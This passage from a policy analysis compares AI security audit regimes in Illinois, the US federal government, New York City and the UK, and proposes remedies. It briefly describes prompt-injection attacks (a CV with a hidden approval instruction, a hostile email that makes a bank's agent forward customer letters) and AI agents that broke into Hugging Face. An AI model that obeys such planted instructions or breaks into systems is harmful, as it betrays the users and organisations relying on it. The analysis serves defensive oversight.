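Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' value will depend on what auditors must examine and who may conduct them. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they will miss any threat the framework left out. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the audits will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's.

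Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a White House timetable, but the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until a month later. The first auditors may therefore have to agree the scope of their work with their clients before they have any official standards to audit against. The timetable also leaves open who counts as an outside auditor.

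Federal testing of models is also hard for other regulators to rely on. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set a voluntary 30-day testing period for highly capable models, according to AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the result as a voluntary framework, not a regulatory regime. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the administration's arrangements a de facto licensing system. But the administration hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A state regulator would learn very little from hearing that a model had been through federal testing.

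### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, is one of the few AI audit rules old enough to have produced results. It concerns bias, not security, but it shows how well a legal duty to hire an outside auditor works in practice.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity category by the highest rate, as in the four-fifths rule.

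If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit also doesn't cover attacks. David C gives the example of a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the applicant. The instruction would work equally well for men and women, so a tool that followed it every time could still get a ratio of 1.

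The city's rules define independent auditors as those who haven't helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, don't work for the employer or vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law hadn't established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left both the tools it covers and the independence of auditors unclear.

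For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for disclosures by 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. Neither the public nor the city can tell whether an employer with no report is ignoring the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software doesn't count.

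The state comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, and received only two in its first two years of enforcement. Staff on the city's helpline failed to direct 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the right place.

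Enforcement that relies on complaints would probably work even worse for security. A job applicant at least knows they were rejected. If a hostile email made the bank's agent forward a customer's letters to a stranger, the customer might never find out.

### The UK's approach

The UK has no general AI law, so its existing regulators apply their own rules to AI. DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025), by a forum of four UK regulators, explains how each of them might use assurance. The most important for the bank is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which holds firms accountable for fair outcomes whatever technology they use. Firms may use assurance to help comply, but "the onus is ultimately on the firm". The bank would therefore still be responsible if the agent leaked customers' letters, even after a favourable audit.

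The other regulators give security uneven attention. The Information Commissioner's Office's list of areas where outside technical assessment would be useful includes accuracy, bias, data labelling and data deletion, but not testing a system by attacking it. The office has also seen AI developers obtain certificates for information security management, but it couldn't learn from such a certificate how a model responds to hostile text.

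Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects telecoms companies and operators of essential digital services to manage security risks in all their technology, whether or not it uses AI. The DRCF points out that guidance for those essential services includes being able to replicate an automated system's decisions. That would be difficult for an agent that can respond differently to the same email, so rules written before language models became widespread can be demanding when a regulator applies them literally.

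The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) proposes a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assessors, and guidance on the information companies should share with them. These could lead to professional certification. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. It preferred to start with individual assessors because the standards needed to accredit firms or certify their procedures were not mature enough.

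That order is reasonable, since nobody can certify a procedure that experts haven't agreed on. But the roadmap does little to address who chooses and pays assessors, and a voluntary code mostly attracts firms that already meet it. A general qualification in AI assurance also doesn't show that someone can break into an agent. The scheme would be more useful to the FCA if it listed security testing as a separate skill.

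### Do existing practice and law already suffice?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that new AI security rules would mostly repeat what competent engineers already know (McKinney and Python, 2026, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*). It says the recent breaches by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face, probably wouldn't have happened if the companies had followed basic security practice. It also says developers didn't detect most of the incidents until long afterwards, because they monitored their tests poorly. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) calls for any new legislation to concentrate on demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law.

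The evidence largely supports them on containment. OpenAI's staff had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the evaluation continue. Better isolation would have helped, however unusual the agents were. The bank's most reliable protections, such as its refund limits and narrow permissions, are also decades-old ideas.

The argument is weaker for attacks on the model itself. Established practice is to separate commands from data, which language models can't do reliably. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) raises a different concern, that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. For example, whether a bank should let an agent pay out money without human approval depends partly on who should bear the losses.

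Under existing law, the FCA can already act against a bank that fails its customers, even without a definition of prompt injection. But this power is mostly useful after harm has occurred. It doesn't help the FCA work out beforehand which banks have an unsafe agent.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control, and to support independent assessments. This would spread responsibility well beyond the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face. That is partly fair, since the bank controls its own refund tool, but users can't fix a model that someone else trained.

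### Remedies

The easiest improvement would be to require a scope statement in every report, listing the attacks the assessor tried, the number of attempts, the access the assessor had and the threats left out. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of the US government agency's report on AI accountability, cites a similar proposal from the accounting firm PwC and suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. The AI Act requires part of this, because the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of cybersecurity against which its maker tested it.

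A scope statement wouldn't catch more flaws by itself. In the earlier example, 23% of the systems that passed would still have a serious flaw, but the regulator would know that the tool didn't cover 60% of serious flaws and could ask for a second test. If another tool covered those flaws and also caught 80% of them, only about 8% of the systems that passed both tests would have a serious flaw. Assessors might respond with long lists of exclusions that nobody reads, so the regulator should specify a short form and the threats it must mention.

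To validate that a tool works as described, the regulator could build 50 test agents with one known flaw each and count how many the tool catches. A tool like the one in the example would catch about 16. The regulator would have to keep the flaws secret and replace them often, or tool makers would tune their products to find those 50 and little else. This is a good job for a public body, because many small buyers would benefit from tests that none of them could afford alone.

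Public bodies can also test AI systems themselves, which avoids the problem of suppliers paying their own assessors. But they have too few specialists to test every bank's agent, so they would do better to focus on the models that many companies build on. Publishing their attacks and results would help every bank that used those models, though each bank would still have to test its own tools and permissions.

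Good evidence supports overseeing auditors. The repeat readings in Gujarat and the New York comptroller's review both showed that rechecking a sample of cases can reveal how unreliable the first check was. Licensing auditors is less certain to help. NTIA notes that strict credentials could reduce an already small supply of qualified people and raise prices. It is probably better to start by repeating some audits, which would also show which qualifications are associated with good work.

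Incident reporting starts from attacks that succeeded rather than from a list of threats. If three banks reported that customers had fooled their AI agents in the same way, the regulator could warn other banks and tool makers could add a test. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among their priorities for AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

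Which attacks get reported depends on how the rules define an incident. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone may go unreported. The bank's wrongful refunds would fall far below any such threshold. A financial regulator could set a much lower threshold by requiring reports of any successful attack that moved money or exposed customer data, and could accept short reports so that small firms could comply. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so the regulator would also need to require adequate logs.

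The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that privacy and communications laws rarely forbid companies from monitoring their AI agents, but that uncertainty about how these laws apply leads companies, especially small ones, to spend too little on logging and on detecting unusual behaviour. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of logging that it considers lawful.

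Liability gives companies a reason to care about flaws that no audit checks for. If the bank had to repay every customer its agent harmed, it would want to know about hostile emails whether or not they were on a checklist. But it is often unclear who should pay. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a debate over whether the US could hold developers responsible for their agents' break-ins under its anti-hacking law, under consumer protection rules or only under new legislation. The anti-hacking law mainly punishes intentional access, and intent is hard to show if nobody told the agent to break in.

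Auditors could be liable too. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, told NTIA that auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". This would make it risky for an auditor to approve a system without testing it, but it could also encourage auditors to promise less, for example by certifying only that a bank has a security policy. Liability would therefore work best alongside a mandatory scope statement, so that auditors couldn't avoid the risk by quietly leaving out the attacks that matter most.
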